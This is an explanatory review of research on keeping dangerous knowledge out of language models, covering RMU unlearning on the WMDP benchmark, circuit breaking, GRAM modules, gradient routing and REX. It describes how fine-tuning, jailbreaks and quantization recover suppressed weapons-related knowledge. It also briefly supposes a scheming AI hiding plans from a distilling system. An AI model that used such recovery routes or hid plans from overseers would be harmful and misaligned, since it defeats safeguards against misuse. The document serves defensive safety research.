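*The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) introduced both the best-known method for removing dangerous knowledge and the test that O'Brien and colleagues later used on their filtered models. (WMDP stands for Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy.) The researchers wanted a public measure of what language models know about weapons that would not help anyone build one. The conference version has 3,668 multiple-choice questions on biology, cybersecurity and chemistry. They cover knowledge that leads up to dangerous knowledge, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. The researchers held back 122 biology questions as too sensitive to publish. One model scored about the same on these as on the public questions, both before and after unlearning, which suggests that the public questions are a reasonable stand-in for more sensitive ones.

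Their unlearning method is representation misdirection for unlearning, or RMU. A language model passes each token through a stack of layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer takes as its input. RMU fine-tunes the model so that, at one chosen layer, dangerous text produces roughly the same list of large, meaningless numbers whatever the text is about. The later layers then receive no useful information about the text. The fine-tuning is meant to leave the activations for ordinary text unchanged.

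The fine-tuning minimizes a total penalty with a forget term and a retain term:

*L* = *L*-forget + *α* · *L*-retain

*L*-forget = average over tokens *t* of dangerous text of ‖*M*-updated(*t*) − *c* · **u**‖²

*L*-retain = average over tokens *t* of ordinary text of ‖*M*-updated(*t*) − *M*-frozen(*t*)‖²

*M*-updated(*t*) is the list of activations for token *t* in the model being modified, and *M*-frozen(*t*) is the same list in an unmodified copy. The vector **u** is a list of random numbers, scaled so that the vector has length 1, which the researchers draw once and keep fixed. *c* sets the size of the target activations. The double bars and the square stand for squared distance, which is the sum of the squared differences between corresponding entries in two lists. *α* sets how much weight the method gives to preserving ordinary behavior.

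If the lists had only two numbers, **u** might be (0.6, 0.8) and *c* might be 10, so the target would be (6, 8). If a token in a virology paper has activations (1, 2), its forget penalty is 5² + 6² = 61, and training moves the activations towards (6, 8) to reduce it. If a token in an ordinary article has drifted from (3, 1) to (3.1, 1), its retain penalty is 0.01. An *α* of 100 raises that to 1 in the total, which is enough to discourage further drift.

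Li and colleagues used research papers and computer code as the dangerous text and Wikipedia articles as the ordinary text. They had also collected harmless biology text for the retain term, but the method worked better with text on quite different subjects, because related text tended to teach the model what it was meant to forget. They applied the method to biology and cybersecurity but not chemistry, because they were unsure the benefit would outweigh the damage to the model. The scores below are percentages before and after RMU, on tests where random guessing scores 25%.

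| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU (general knowledge) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 |
| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 |

This was a large improvement over three earlier methods, the best of which reduced Zephyr's biology score only to 43.8% and also took seven points off its general knowledge score.

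The overall MMLU score dropped only slightly, but the models lost more in the subjects closest to the forget domain. They retained their knowledge of college biology and computer science, while their scores on introductory virology and computer security fell sharply. *Feature-Selective Representation Misdirection for Machine Unlearning* (2025), which proposes a successor to RMU, attributes this loss to RMU's random target, which disturbs all the activations on a dangerous text alike, including those that harmless subjects share with it. Li and colleagues suggested that companies serve the unlearned model to the public and keep the original for approved users such as virologists and security professionals.

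The biology scores are also lower than a loss of knowledge alone would explain. Zephyr scored 31%, but a model that had only lost its knowledge of virology should still score around 50%, as other models did when O'Brien and colleagues hid the questions from them. RMU seems to have left Zephyr unable to process such text at all.

Li and colleagues did look for hidden knowledge. They checked the models' internal activity for the right answers, as Gabe M had suggested, but their simple statistical classifiers scored only slightly above chance. They also ran an automated jailbreak on two prompts. It broke the original Yi-34B in under 50 steps but got only gibberish from the unlearned version after 2,500 steps, or more than seven hours of computing. Even so, they wrote that RMU "perhaps obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it", because it changes only three layers. They did not count fine-tuning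 as part of the threat, since the owner of a closed model can apply unlearning after any fine-tuning by customers, an option the owner of an open-weight model doesn't have.

Circuit breaking, which Andy Zou (one of Li's co-authors) and others introduced later in 2024, is a similar method. It too fine-tunes a model on harmful and harmless text and holds the activations on harmless text near their original values. On harmful text, it penalizes any similarity between the new activations and the original ones until the two are at right angles, rather than pushing the new ones toward a fixed target. This is meant to disrupt the model as it starts to produce something harmful, however the user phrased the request, so it targets behavior more than a body of facts. Circuit breaking makes jailbreaks harder, but O'Brien and colleagues found that fine-tuning soon undid it.

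### What further training brings back

In 2024 Jakub Łucki and colleagues showed that attacks can recover knowledge from unlearned models when they should fail if the knowledge were gone. One such attack is a small amount of fine-tuning. An objection to such results is that a model trained on virology may have learned the subject afresh rather than recovered it.

Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, designed a test that avoids this problem. They used sets of facts that can't be inferred from one another, such as the years of unrelated events in the twentieth century. They made a model unlearn the whole set, retrained it on four fifths of the facts and tested it on the remaining fifth. Since the year of a treaty doesn't reveal the year of a shipwreck, a model that now gets the shipwreck right must have had the date in its weights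 all along.

They tried this on the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 after three kinds of unlearning. One was RMU. Another, gradient difference, trains normally on other text but reverses the sign of the gradient on the forget set, as Glarou and Jaggi did during pretraining. The last trained the model on wrong answers. For all three, retraining on 628 questions brought accuracy on facts not covered by those questions back to at least 88% of its original level. This held for historical dates, MMLU subjects and a version of WMDP without overlapping questions. Even when they applied RMU so heavily that the model's accuracy on other material dropped to 25%, retraining recovered most of the dates.

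The 88% figure slightly overstates the recovery because it includes lucky guesses, but most of the knowledge still came back. If a model originally scored 65%, 88% of that is about 57%, which is 80% of its original lead over chance.

The exception was a set of invented birthdays, which Deeb and Roger first taught the model by fine-tuning and then made it unlearn. After gradient difference or training on wrong answers, retraining recovered less than 35% of the accuracy, though RMU again failed. They suspect that fine-tuning changes a model only superficially, so its effects are easier to reverse than those of pretraining. If so, researchers who test unlearning on made-up facts for convenience, as some do, will overestimate how durable it is.

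Newer tests give similar results for RMU. In *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks*, Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2026) applied the same procedure to a later version of Llama. RMU cut its biology score from 64.0% to 26.7%, and retraining raised it to 49.8%. Its cybersecurity score fell from 57.6% to 28.7%, then rose back to 54.6% with retraining. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports substantial recovery from RMU without any retraining. Another method lost 64% of its effect in the same way, but two others showed no confirmed recovery.

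Knowledge can also return when nobody is trying to recover it. Developers often compress a model before release by quantization, which stores each parameter less precisely. At 4 bits, each parameter can take only 16 values, and the model needs about a quarter of the memory. Sadhu, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) compressed unlearned models this way in *Forgetting That Sticks*. Where a method had achieved substantial forgetting, scores on the forbidden subject rose again by roughly 5 to 7 percentage points. They also cite a 2025 study that reported recovery of up to 83%.

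Their explanation is rounding. Unlearning typically spreads its changes over billions of parameters, and a single parameter may move by about 0.000001. The 16 permitted values lie at least 0.00084 apart, so most parameters round to the same value as they would have without unlearning. The methods that survived compression had mostly done very little, lowering scores by 1.6 points on average. Sadhu and colleagues, who work at the company Lexsi Labs, propose concentrating the changes in about 3% of the parameters and making each one large enough to survive rounding. With their method, compression lowered the biology score by a further four points. They did not run RMU in these experiments, so its resistance to compression remains unclear.

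### Why the knowledge is still there

Most researchers now think that the usual methods suppress knowledge but leave it in the weights. Deeb and Roger define true removal strictly, as zero mutual information between the answer and the unlearned weights. For example, if a model has truly unlearned that the World Health Organization was founded in 1948, nobody should be able to tell from its weights whether it was trained in a world where the founding year was 1948 or one where it was 1949.

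Casper argued in 2023 that fine-tuning puts no pressure on a model to discard knowledge it no longer shows. Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, tested this under ideal conditions. They trained a small model on English and Korean, and an "oracle" on English alone. Then they fine-tuned the bilingual model until its outputs on both languages were almost identical to the oracle's, so that it appeared to have forgotten Korean. But when they trained both models on Korean text, the bilingual model relearned Korean much faster than the oracle learned it. A third model, trained from random weights to copy the oracle, learned Korean about as slowly as the oracle did. They found the same pattern in arithmetic, where the models had to forget multiplication and division.

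The copy and the bilingual model had the same teacher and gave nearly the same outputs, so the difference between them must come from their starting weights. Training the copy to more closely match a model that lacks the knowledge will not fix this, and no test of the copy's answers can detect it.

Xiao and colleagues explain in more detail what goes wrong. They found that unlearning mostly shifts a model's activations along a few dominant directions, in which activations vary strongly and which many texts share. Retraining on almost any related text pushes the activations back along those directions, often undoing more than 90% of the shift. Changes in the many directions where activations vary only weakly are much harder to reverse.

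A model that recovers unlearned knowledge may not have retained it, because a good general model may learn something new quickly. *Source-Free Class Relearning* (Dehghani, Piantanida and Shateri, 2026) therefore compared image classifiers that had unlearned one category of object with a classifier that had never seen it. Several unlearning methods allowed substantial recovery, but only some allowed more than the classifier that had never seen the category. A durability test without such a comparison, or without independent facts like Deeb and Roger's, can make unlearning look worse than it is.

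Zhang, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, reviewed 187 works on keeping information out of models and found shallow forgetting in both image and text models. They also derived what they describe as the first guarantee of how deep the forgetting goes. It limits how much knowledge can return when someone changes the weights by a given amount, but an attacker can change them by more. The guarantee applies to certified unlearning, which is untraining in Triantafillou's sense and comes with a proof that the resulting model closely resembles one retrained without the forget set.

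### Copying the model and leaving the knowledge behind

The Korean experiment also suggested a remedy. Lee and colleagues first applied an ordinary unlearning method to a model, then used distillation, training a new model (the student) with random starting weights to reproduce the outputs of the first (the teacher). The student learns only from the teacher's outputs, so knowledge that unlearning suppressed in the teacher doesn't pass to it. In some cases the students relearned the forbidden subject almost as slowly as models trained on perfectly filtered data.

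A student model also inherits its teacher's faults. In the arithmetic experiment, distillation helped less when RMU had been used on the teacher. That teacher had only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, compared with 80% for a rival method, and it still got 6.8% of the multiplication and division right.

Training a student from scratch is expensive, so Lee and colleagues also tried damaging the unlearned model partly and using distillation to repair it. The damaged weights are

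(1 − *α*) · (unlearned weights) + *α* · *β* · (random noise)

This *α* is unrelated to the *α* in RMU. When it is 0, the model is unchanged, and as it approaches 1, the old weights disappear. *β* sets the strength of the noise and mattered much less. With more damage, the unlearning was more durable, but the repair took more computation. At the strongest setting, the unlearning was as durable as retraining on perfectly filtered data and took 60% to 80% as much computation.

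That is a modest saving for a method whose main attraction was avoiding retraining. Lee and colleagues stress another advantage, that a developer has to label only about 0.01% of the training data. They considered precisely filtering a whole training set impractical, but the filter O'Brien and colleagues published two months later takes little compute, which weakens that argument. Distillation makes most sense for companies that already use it to produce smaller, cheaper versions of their models, since they need only add an unlearning step beforehand.

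The evidence on realistic models is also more limited. Lee and colleagues applied partial damage and repair to Gemma 2, a model with 2 billion parameters, and it became harder to retrain on the WMDP subjects. But it lost 4.88% on MMLU, and other methods offered a similar balance between forgetting and general ability. They attributed this to a very short repair, which used text amounting to 0.015% of the original training data.

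Xiao and colleagues took a cheaper route, based on their finding about directions. Their method, minor component unlearning (MCU), leaves the dominant directions out of the calculation, so that the pressure to forget falls on the minor ones. They combined it with two recent techniques. MLP breaking resembles circuit breaking but acts on the parts of each layer where models are thought to store facts. CIR removes the dominant directions from each adjustment of the weights. These are the biology results, again in percent:

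| Method | Score after unlearning | Score after retraining | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 64.0 | – | 65.1 |
| RMU | 26.7 | 49.8 | 45.5 |
| MLP breaking with CIR | 22.1 | 29.7 | 64.8 |
| MLP breaking with CIR and MCU | 22.8 | 26.4 | 64.5 |

With all three techniques, the score stayed close to chance after retraining, and the model kept nearly all its general knowledge. Most of the gain in biology came from the two older techniques. MCU helped more in cybersecurity, where it lowered the post-retraining score from 37.2% to 31.6%.

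These are the best durability figures for unlearning so far, but they come from a mild attack that used a set of test questions, far less text than the scientific papers O'Brien and colleagues used to attack their filtered models. Xiao and colleagues also did not test jailbreaks or compression, and no change to the weights stops a user from supplying the missing knowledge in the prompt. Rathi and Radford found that filtering outlasted RMU, but they did not test the newer methods, so nobody yet knows whether those last as long as filtering.

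### Controlling outputs instead

Alkhatib and colleagues (October 2026) argue that developers should aim for a statistical guarantee about an unlearned model's outputs, such as an upper limit on how often it produces harmful content. They think much of the field is pursuing the wrong goal by trying to make the model's weights resemble those of a model retrained without the forget set.

One of their reasons is that similar weights don't guarantee similar behavior. For example, if a model computes *a* · *b* · *x*, where the parameter *a* is 1,000 and the input *x* is 10, raising the parameter *b* from 1 to 1.01 changes the output by 100. Another is that a company may be able to fake the evidence by constructing a training record that omits the deleted data but still leads to the same weights. They also point out that even the retrained model may misbehave, since generative models have reproduced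 copyrighted material they never trained on. Triantafillou and colleagues would reply that this last case is a failure of untraining, and that removing the whole subject is a different target.

Alkhatib and colleagues point to conformal prediction as a model for such guarantees. A developer tests a trained model on examples it has not seen and measures how far its predictions are from the right answers. The developer uses these errors to calculate a threshold, then accepts every answer within it. The accepted set will contain the right answer at least, say, 95% of the time, regardless of how the model works internally.

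The 95% holds only if new cases come from the same source as the test examples. That is a fair assumption for ordinary customers, but an attacker will look for unusual prompts that the developer didn't test. The guarantee also covers only the model the developer tested, not modified copies of an open-weight model. Alkhatib and colleagues say they would rather have a model that was trained on someone's private data but is certified not to reveal it than one that was never trained on the data and might reveal it anyway. That preference is reasonable for privacy in a closed model, but the certified model still has the knowledge, so its safety depends on the same sort of control over outputs that unlearning was supposed to make less important.

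## Confining knowledge to removable parts of a model

Filtering and unlearning both leave a model without knowledge of a subject, whoever is using it. A hospital virologist gets the same reduced model as an anonymous user, unless the developer also keeps a full version for approved customers. To offer virology to one customer and cybersecurity to another, a developer would have to filter the data and train a separate model for each combination of subjects, which would be extremely expensive at the size of a leading commercial model.

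Localization lets a developer get all of these models from one training run. The developer trains the model so that its knowledge of each sensitive subject is stored in a separate group of weights, then switches each group on or off for a given customer. The most developed version is GRAM (gradient-routed auxiliary modules), which Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) present in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*. Most of them work at the technology company AE Studio, and they published the work with Anthropic in July. They point out that companies now vet customers for whole models and accounts, so a user gets either everything a model can do or a model that is weaker on every subject. With GRAM, access would work more like government compartments, where a person is cleared for one body of information at a time.

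### How GRAM divides a model

Each layer of a typical language model has an attention part, which moves information between tokens, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron), which processes each token separately and is thought to store many of the model's facts. GRAM places several small extra MLPs beside the ordinary one in every layer. The ordinary MLP is the core module, and each extra one is an auxiliary module for one sensitive subject. The layer adds up the outputs of whichever modules are on:

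*h*-out = *m*₁ · *E*₁(*h*-in) + *m*₂ · *E*₂(*h*-in) + … + *m*ₙ · *E*ₙ(*h*-in)

*h*-in is the list of activations that enters the modules, *E*₁ is the core module, and *E*₂ to *E*ₙ are the auxiliary modules. Each *m* is 1 if its module is on and 0 if it is off, and *m*₁ is always 1. Suppose the core produces (2, 1) for some token and the virology module produces (0.5, −3). The output is (2.5, −2) with the virology module on and (2, 1) with it off.

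Before training, the developer sorts the text into a general set and one set per sensitive subject. On a batch of virology text, the core and the virology module both run, so the module can rely on the core for grammar and general science. Training always updates the virology module on these batches. It updates the core, the attention parts and everything else the subjects share on only some of them, which was half in the main experiment. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models*, a summary for general readers, simplifies this by describing the general weights as frozen whenever the model learns from virology text.

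The core runs and learns on every batch of general text. On a fifth of these batches in the main experiment, one randomly chosen auxiliary module also ran and learned, which trained the core to work with or without a module attached. After training, the developer sets *m* to 0 for every subject the user isn't allowed to access, or deletes those modules.

### What the compute ratio measures

Roland and colleagues measure a model's knowledge of a subject by how well it predicts text about it. They compare each model with a baseline, an ordinary model trained on all the data, and report a compute ratio:

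compute ratio = (training steps the baseline needed to predict the text this well) / (steps in the baseline's full training run)

To calculate the compute ratio, they record the baseline's average penalty on the subject about 100 times during training. They fit the curve *L*(*s*) = *A* · (*s* + *s*₀)^(−*α*) to these points, where *L*(*s*) is the penalty after *s* training steps and *A*, *s*₀ and *α* are constants. They then use the curve to find how many steps the baseline needed to reach a given penalty. For example, suppose the baseline trains for 20,000 steps. If a model without its virology module predicts virology papers as well as the baseline did at step 12,000, its compute ratio is 12,000/20,000, or 0.6.

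Ideally, the ratio is at least 1 on permitted subjects and 0 on removed ones. Even a perfectly filtered model stays well above 0 on removed subjects, because much of what helps a model predict a virology paper is knowledge of ordinary English. A low ratio is therefore meaningful only when compared with a filtered model's ratio.

The first test used two million computer-written children's stories on 48 topics. Roland and colleagues gave a 26-million-parameter model a separate module for each of four topics, including alien encounters and deadlines. The other 44 topics formed the general set. For comparison, they trained five filtered models, one on the general set alone and four on the general set plus a different one of the four topics. They also tried two methods that take less compute. In the first, they trained a model on the general set, froze it, and trained a small add-on, called a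 LoRA adapter, for each topic. The second, MaxEnt, is an unlearning method that makes a finished model's predictions on a subject as uncertain as possible. The attack in the last column was a short round of fine-tuning on the removed topics.

| Method | General topics | Permitted topics | Removed topics | Removed topics after attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Filtering | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
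| GRAM | 0.94 | 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| LoRA adapters | 0.84 | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.77 |
| MaxEnt | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.84 | 0.98 |

GRAM's results were very close to those of filtering in every column. The effect of removing a module can be seen in the model's continuations of a story that opens with a boy called Samuel waking to a strange whirring sound. With its alien module, the model wrote that he found a small glowing alien in the yard. Without the module, it wrote that he found tiny robots working in the fields. The story was still coherent, and robots are a reasonable guess for a model with very little knowledge of aliens.

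The results depended considerably on how often sensitive text updated the core. The compute ratio was 0.69 on removed topics and 0.88 on permitted ones when sensitive text never updated the core, and 0.89 and 1.04 when it always did. A developer therefore has to choose a balance between cleaner removal and a better model for vetted users.

### Virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and Lisp

The second test used an 800-million-parameter model and real text. The general set had 16 billion tokens of web pages, computer code and scientific papers. Four smaller sets, of about 40 million tokens each, covered virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and code in Lisp, an uncommon programming language. Lisp stood in for specialized code such as a company's private software. Roland and colleagues put ordinary scientific papers in the general set so that the modules would hold knowledge of a subject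 and not just the format of a research paper.

GRAM again roughly matched the filtered models on general text, permitted subjects and removed subjects, after one training run instead of five. LoRA adapters did too, and they are simpler to add to an existing training process. The case for GRAM over adapters therefore rests on two other tests, which covered combining subjects and missing labels.

Four modules that can each be on or off give 16 configurations, and filtering would need 16 training runs to produce them all. The configurations with several modules on are useful only if the modules work together. With all four on, GRAM predicted virology text as well as with the virology module alone, although it had never trained in that configuration. When the researchers switched on all four adapters instead, performance fell in every subject. They don't yet know why GRAM's modules combine better.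 A developer can also turn a module partly on by multiplying its output by a number between 0 and 1, and the model's performance on that module's subject rises smoothly with the number.

Removal resisted fine-tuning about as well as filtering did, while fine-tuning undid most of MaxEnt's effect. But the attack used only about half a million tokens per subject (roughly 85 scientific papers), far fewer than O'Brien and colleagues used against their filtered models. Roland and colleagues say their attack models a limited adversary, and they expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge.

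Roland and colleagues also trained models at seven sizes from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, increasing the amount of training text with model size. GRAM and adapters stayed close to a filtered model at every size. Larger models fell further behind their baselines on removed subjects and recovered less under attack. The researchers suspect that a small model's progress on any subject is mostly progress in general English, which removal doesn't affect, while a large baseline goes on to learn the subject itself.

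The result on attacks is partly due to the test's design. The attacker had half a million tokens at every model size, which was about 22% as much virology text as the smallest baseline had trained on but only 0.2% as much as the largest. The ratios are also relative to baselines that improve with size. Roland and colleagues note that the bigger models were still better, in absolute terms, at the subjects they were not supposed to know.

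### Why a missed document does less harm

GRAM builds on gradient routing, which Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Gradient Routing*. A gradient gives the direction and size of the change to each weight that would lower the penalty fastest. Gradient routing multiplies chosen parts of the gradient by a number that depends on the text. Multiplying by 1 leaves learning unchanged, and multiplying by 0 blocks it.

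In one experiment, researchers trained a model so that when the next word was "California", most of its layers could learn only through a single number in their activations. After training, that number was also linked to the related words "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", even though the researchers had routed only "California" to it.

The researchers then routed 20 words such as "virus", "RNA" and "vaccine" to a small group of units in a 700-million-parameter model and deleted the units. At first, this worsened the model's predictions on general text even more than on virology text. After brief retraining on general text and two virology documents, the model's prediction loss remained 0.182 above its original level on virology text, but only 0.032 above on general text. The virology figure barely changed when the researchers excluded the 20 words from the calculation, so the model had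 lost more than the ability to predict those words.

*Beyond Data Filtering* (Shilov, Cloud and colleagues, 2025) refined the technique into selective gradient masking. The earlier version blocked the gradient at the activations of a few layers, which also distorted what other weights learned and let some sensitive text affect the general weights. On sensitive text, the new version calculates the whole gradient as usual, then sets the entries for general weights to zero in every layer before the update. On text with a reliable general label, it also switches off the sensitive part of the model so that the rest learns to work without it. Text with no clear label updates all the weights as usual.

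This tolerance for unlabelled text is the main advantage over filtering. If a filter misses a virology paper, the whole model learns from it. With routing, the virology module has already learned from the labelled papers, so it becomes active on the missed one too and improves the prediction. That leaves less error for the general weights to correct, so they learn less about virology, an effect Cloud and colleagues call absorption.

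Shilov and colleagues measured how much knowledge still leaks into the rest of the model, using a small model trained on English and Spanish stories, with Spanish as the knowledge to be removed. They left a fifth of the Spanish text, or 144 million tokens, unlabelled. After they deleted the part of the model meant to hold Spanish, it was as good at Spanish as an ordinary model that had seen only 965,000 tokens of it. Leakage was therefore about 0.7% (965,000 / 144,000,000). For a filter that missed the same text, it would be 100% by definition. Leakage fell as models grew, though the largest had only 64 million parameters.

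The researchers checked the explanation by measuring which weights changed most in response to unlabelled text. Spanish text mainly changed the Spanish part, as absorption predicts. But the general weights received updates of similar size from both languages, so update size can't fully explain why the general weights learned so little Spanish.

A more realistic task was to remove biology from a 254-million-parameter model trained on Wikipedia. Selective gradient masking left the model worse at biology than either of two data filters did, one that removed biology articles and a stricter one that also removed medicine, chemistry and environmental science. The method slowed learning on general subjects by about 5%. An attacker needed about 92 million tokens of biology to undo either the masking or the strict filtering, compared with 13 million for the unlearning method RMU.

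GRAM showed the same tolerance when Roland and colleagues hid the labels on half of the training text. The compute ratio on removed subjects was 0.60 for GRAM and 0.85 for both filtering and adapters, which had to treat unlabelled text as general. GRAM did slightly worse on general text, at 0.96 against 0.99 for filtering. However, they chose the unlabelled half without regard to its content, while a real classifier tends to miss unusual documents. A module trained on typical virology papers may not respond to unusual ones either, and they list such errors as an open question.

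### Moving knowledge out of a finished model

All of these methods require training from scratch. *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control* (Jin, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes REX, a method for existing models. It works on mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer contains many small MLPs called experts, and a router sends each token to a few of them. Qwen3.5, one of the three open-weight models the paper uses, has 256 experts per layer and uses eight for each token.

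REX adds eight new experts to each layer, copied from the existing experts that dangerous text uses much more often than general text does. It weakens the originals and trains the model on both kinds of text. Dangerous text updates only the new experts, while general text updates only the old ones and can't use the new ones. Extra penalties train the router to keep the two kinds of text apart. The developer then deletes the new experts and applies a light version of RMU to the remaining model.

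The table gives scores on the WMDP biology test, in percent. The last two columns show scores after Jin and colleagues also fine-tuned the models on 250 million tokens of ordinary instructions, with life-science material removed.

| Model | Original | New experts deleted | After RMU as well | Fine-tuned with new experts restored, then deleted | Fine-tuned without them |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 83.2 | 62.9 | 32.4 | 42.8 | 63.0 |
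| Intern-S2 | 83.4 | 64.3 | 29.6 | 55.0 | 64.6 |
| Gemma 4 | 78.9 | 70.2 | 33.6 | 41.3 | 55.7 |

Deleting the experts removed less than half of the models' lead over chance, which means that much of the knowledge was stored elsewhere and was left for RMU to remove. Jin and colleagues emphasize the result in the fifth column, where Qwen3.5 rose only to 42.8%, while a model treated with RMU alone rose from 44.1% to 78.3%. But that result depends on having the new experts in place during fine-tuning, so that they absorb whatever the model relearns. A developer can do this before release, but someone who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. Their situation is closer to the last column, where training on harmless text alone brought the score back to between 56% and 65%. That is still better than RMU alone, but an attacker would train the model on virology papers rather than harmless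 text.

REX seems to have moved knowledge rather than destroyed it. When Jin and colleagues put the experts back into the cleaned Qwen3.5, its score rose from 32.4% to 80.8%, so a vetted user would lose little. On Intern-S2, restoring the experts brought the score only to 61.9%, although later fine-tuning raised it to 78.6%.

### Subjects that do not separate cleanly

All these methods assume that a developer can define where the dangerous subject begins and ends. Cloud and colleagues, like one of Casper's readers, worry that a model could learn enough about biological weapons from ordinary biology. Removing enough biology to prevent this could make the model useless for the subject. Cloud and colleagues think localization may allow a better compromise than filtering, but they do not think it avoids the trade-off.

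In the REX results, ten biology and health subjects made up 15% of the questions on MMLU, the general knowledge exam, but 57% to 75% of the points the models lost when biology was the forget domain. Intern-S2 scored 68.2% in those subjects after the full treatment, compared with 85.8% after the RMU step alone. Jin and colleagues take this as a sign that their method removes knowledge that RMU only hides, but a doctor using the public model would still notice the lower accuracy.

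It is also unclear how well GRAM's results carry over to working assistants. Roland and colleagues, like Shilov and colleagues before them, tested how well models predict text, not whether they can answer questions or plan an experiment. Roland's team also doesn't know whether the fine-tuning that turns a model into an assistant would weaken the separation between modules. The gap between the two versions of each REX model mostly remained after such fine-tuning, which is encouraging, but REX is a different method. Anthropic has not used GRAM in any production model and isn't sure it ever will.

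As with filtering, a user could supply the missing knowledge in the context. When Roland and colleagues posted their work on the forum LessWrong, a reader asked whether GRAM would still be useful once models can learn continually or work out missing knowledge. The reply was that the owner of a closed model could still notice a user supplying large amounts of virology material, and that a model needs far more computation to read all that material than to use knowledge it already has.

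### Deciding who gets a module

Wybitul (2025) points out in *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* that the same question can be harmless or dangerous depending on who asks it. A vaccine researcher might ask which features of a virus human antibodies recognize, but so might someone trying to evade a vaccine. Refusal training and output classifiers can only distinguish the two by the user's own words, which may be lies. Wybitul, who also worked on gradient routing, proposes relying on verified facts about the user instead.

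In this design, the model contains a virology module behind a gate that opens when an answer needs it. When the gate opens, a separate program checks whether the user has permission for virology and stops the answer if not. The check relies on the model's own gate instead of a weaker outside monitor that a clever model or user could exploit. The proposal is untested, and it restricts output more than knowledge, because the module stays in place for everyone. GRAM could use the same permissions but leave the module out from the start for users without access.

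Most uses would require no verification. Advanced bioengineering, chemical synthesis and advanced cybersecurity would require an institutional email address and confirmation from a representative of the institution. Wybitul acknowledges problems with privacy and unequal access, and that harmless questions will sometimes trigger verification. A self-employed security researcher might have nobody to vouch for them, and a malicious employee of a university laboratory would pass.

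In the navy example's terms, an institution's confirmation is more like a clearance than a need to know, because it establishes who the user is but not that their current task requires virology. Separate modules would let a company apply the need-to-know rule by granting access to one subject for one project and withdrawing it afterwards, but someone would have to review each request. *Examining Data Compartmentalization for AI Governance*, by Mitchell, Triantafillou and Kairouz, suggests that separating groups of data could also help enforce permitted uses and expiry dates.

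For open-weight models, the developer would make the decision once, by deleting the sensitive modules before release. AE Studio's *GRAM momentum edition*, a company newsletter, reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has named the research as one promising way to make such models safer. But if the developer kept the modules for vetted customers, it would have to guard them closely. The virology module in the 800-million-parameter test has 49.2 million parameters, which at two bytes each would fit in a file of about 100 megabytes. Anyone who obtained that file could add it to the public model and restore its knowledge of virology without any training.

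## Training a model on a narrow domain

Filtering, unlearning and localization all remove part of a broad body of knowledge. A developer could instead start with a system that has almost no knowledge and train it only on what one line of work requires. Casper called this passive scoping. Subjects that nobody thought about stay out by default, which is the advantage Saltzer and Schroeder saw in a list of permissions.

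*Keep the Future Human* (2023), which argues against building AI with general human-level abilities, defines narrow AI as a system that developers deliberately train for one or a few tasks, such as playing chess, and must retrain for any others. Training on a simple goal can still produce a surprisingly general system. Language models are trained only to predict words, but predicting text well takes many different abilities. A developer who wants a narrow model therefore has to restrict its training data.

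### Drexler's nearly empty learner

Eric Drexler worked out a detailed plan of this kind in *MDL Intelligence Distillation* (2015), a technical report from Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. He imagines that AI systems can already build better AI systems, that nobody understands what these systems contain, and that commercial pressure ensures people will use them anyway. Nobody yet knows how to make a superintelligent agent safe, and Drexler wants to get useful work out of these AI systems in the meantime, including work on that problem.

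His plan begins by separating the ability to learn from what a system has learned. He describes AI improvement as an operation:

Improve(base AI, object AI, measure) → new AI

The base AI rewrites the object AI to do better on the chosen measure. If the measure is intelligence, the result is a smarter and possibly dangerous system. Drexler instead chooses minimum description length (the "MDL" of the title), which favors the system with the shortest complete specification. The new AI must still be able to learn a wide range of tasks with suitable teaching. Because stored facts lengthen the specification and a teacher can supply them later, the process tends to remove them. Drexler calls this distillation, but in Lee and colleagues' unlearning experiments the term means training a student model to copy a teacher's outputs.

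Drexler expects distillation to remove hidden plans too, because a plan to act in the outside world has to include specific facts about that world. Even if a devious system hid a plan inside a part it needs for its tasks, he argues, the distilling system could build a simpler part with the same function, and nobody would have to understand the old part to discard it. This works only if the distilling system isn't scheming, so he suggests going back to a saved copy from before any such danger arose.

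The next step is knowledge metering, or controlling what the empty learner is taught. Teachers give it general lessons in how to learn, then a checked curriculum in one specialty. A specialist in hypersonic aircraft would study structures, heat and aerodynamics but not language or politics. Its developers have a record of everything they taught it, even if they may be unable to read its internal workings.

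A specialist system could also learn from its tasks. One that designs aircraft for a thousand customers could learn something about the customers. Drexler therefore proposes that the operator save a copy of the specialist (a checkpoint) and restart from it for each task, so that the system retains nothing from earlier tasks. A looser policy would let it keep compact results such as theorems or circuit designs. The developer could also distill the specialist a second time, after its training, to remove its ability to learn.

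A narrow specialist can usually solve only part of a problem, so Drexler combines several. In his engineering example, one specialist discusses the customer's needs in words and sketches, and another turns those needs into a formal specification. Others generate designs and test them in simulation, and a curator stores the good ones in a catalog. The specialists that do the engineering never need to understand people, because a separate one talks to the customer.

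### Facts that a learner could not guess

Bostrom worried that a superintelligence restricted to peptide chemistry might work out facts about other subjects. Drexler answers that much of what we know is historically contingent, meaning that it could have turned out otherwise. Human infants can learn any language, but intelligence alone wouldn't give them a vocabulary. Drexler argues that a system guessing at words would likewise have no basis for producing a dictionary of English rather than Chinese, Klingon or Chicomuceltec, an extinct Mayan language. He says most of the content of fields such as biology is also contingent, as is chemistry insofar as it depends on physical quantities like the mass of the electron. An isolated learner could presumably work out only the formal sciences, such as mathematics and logic.

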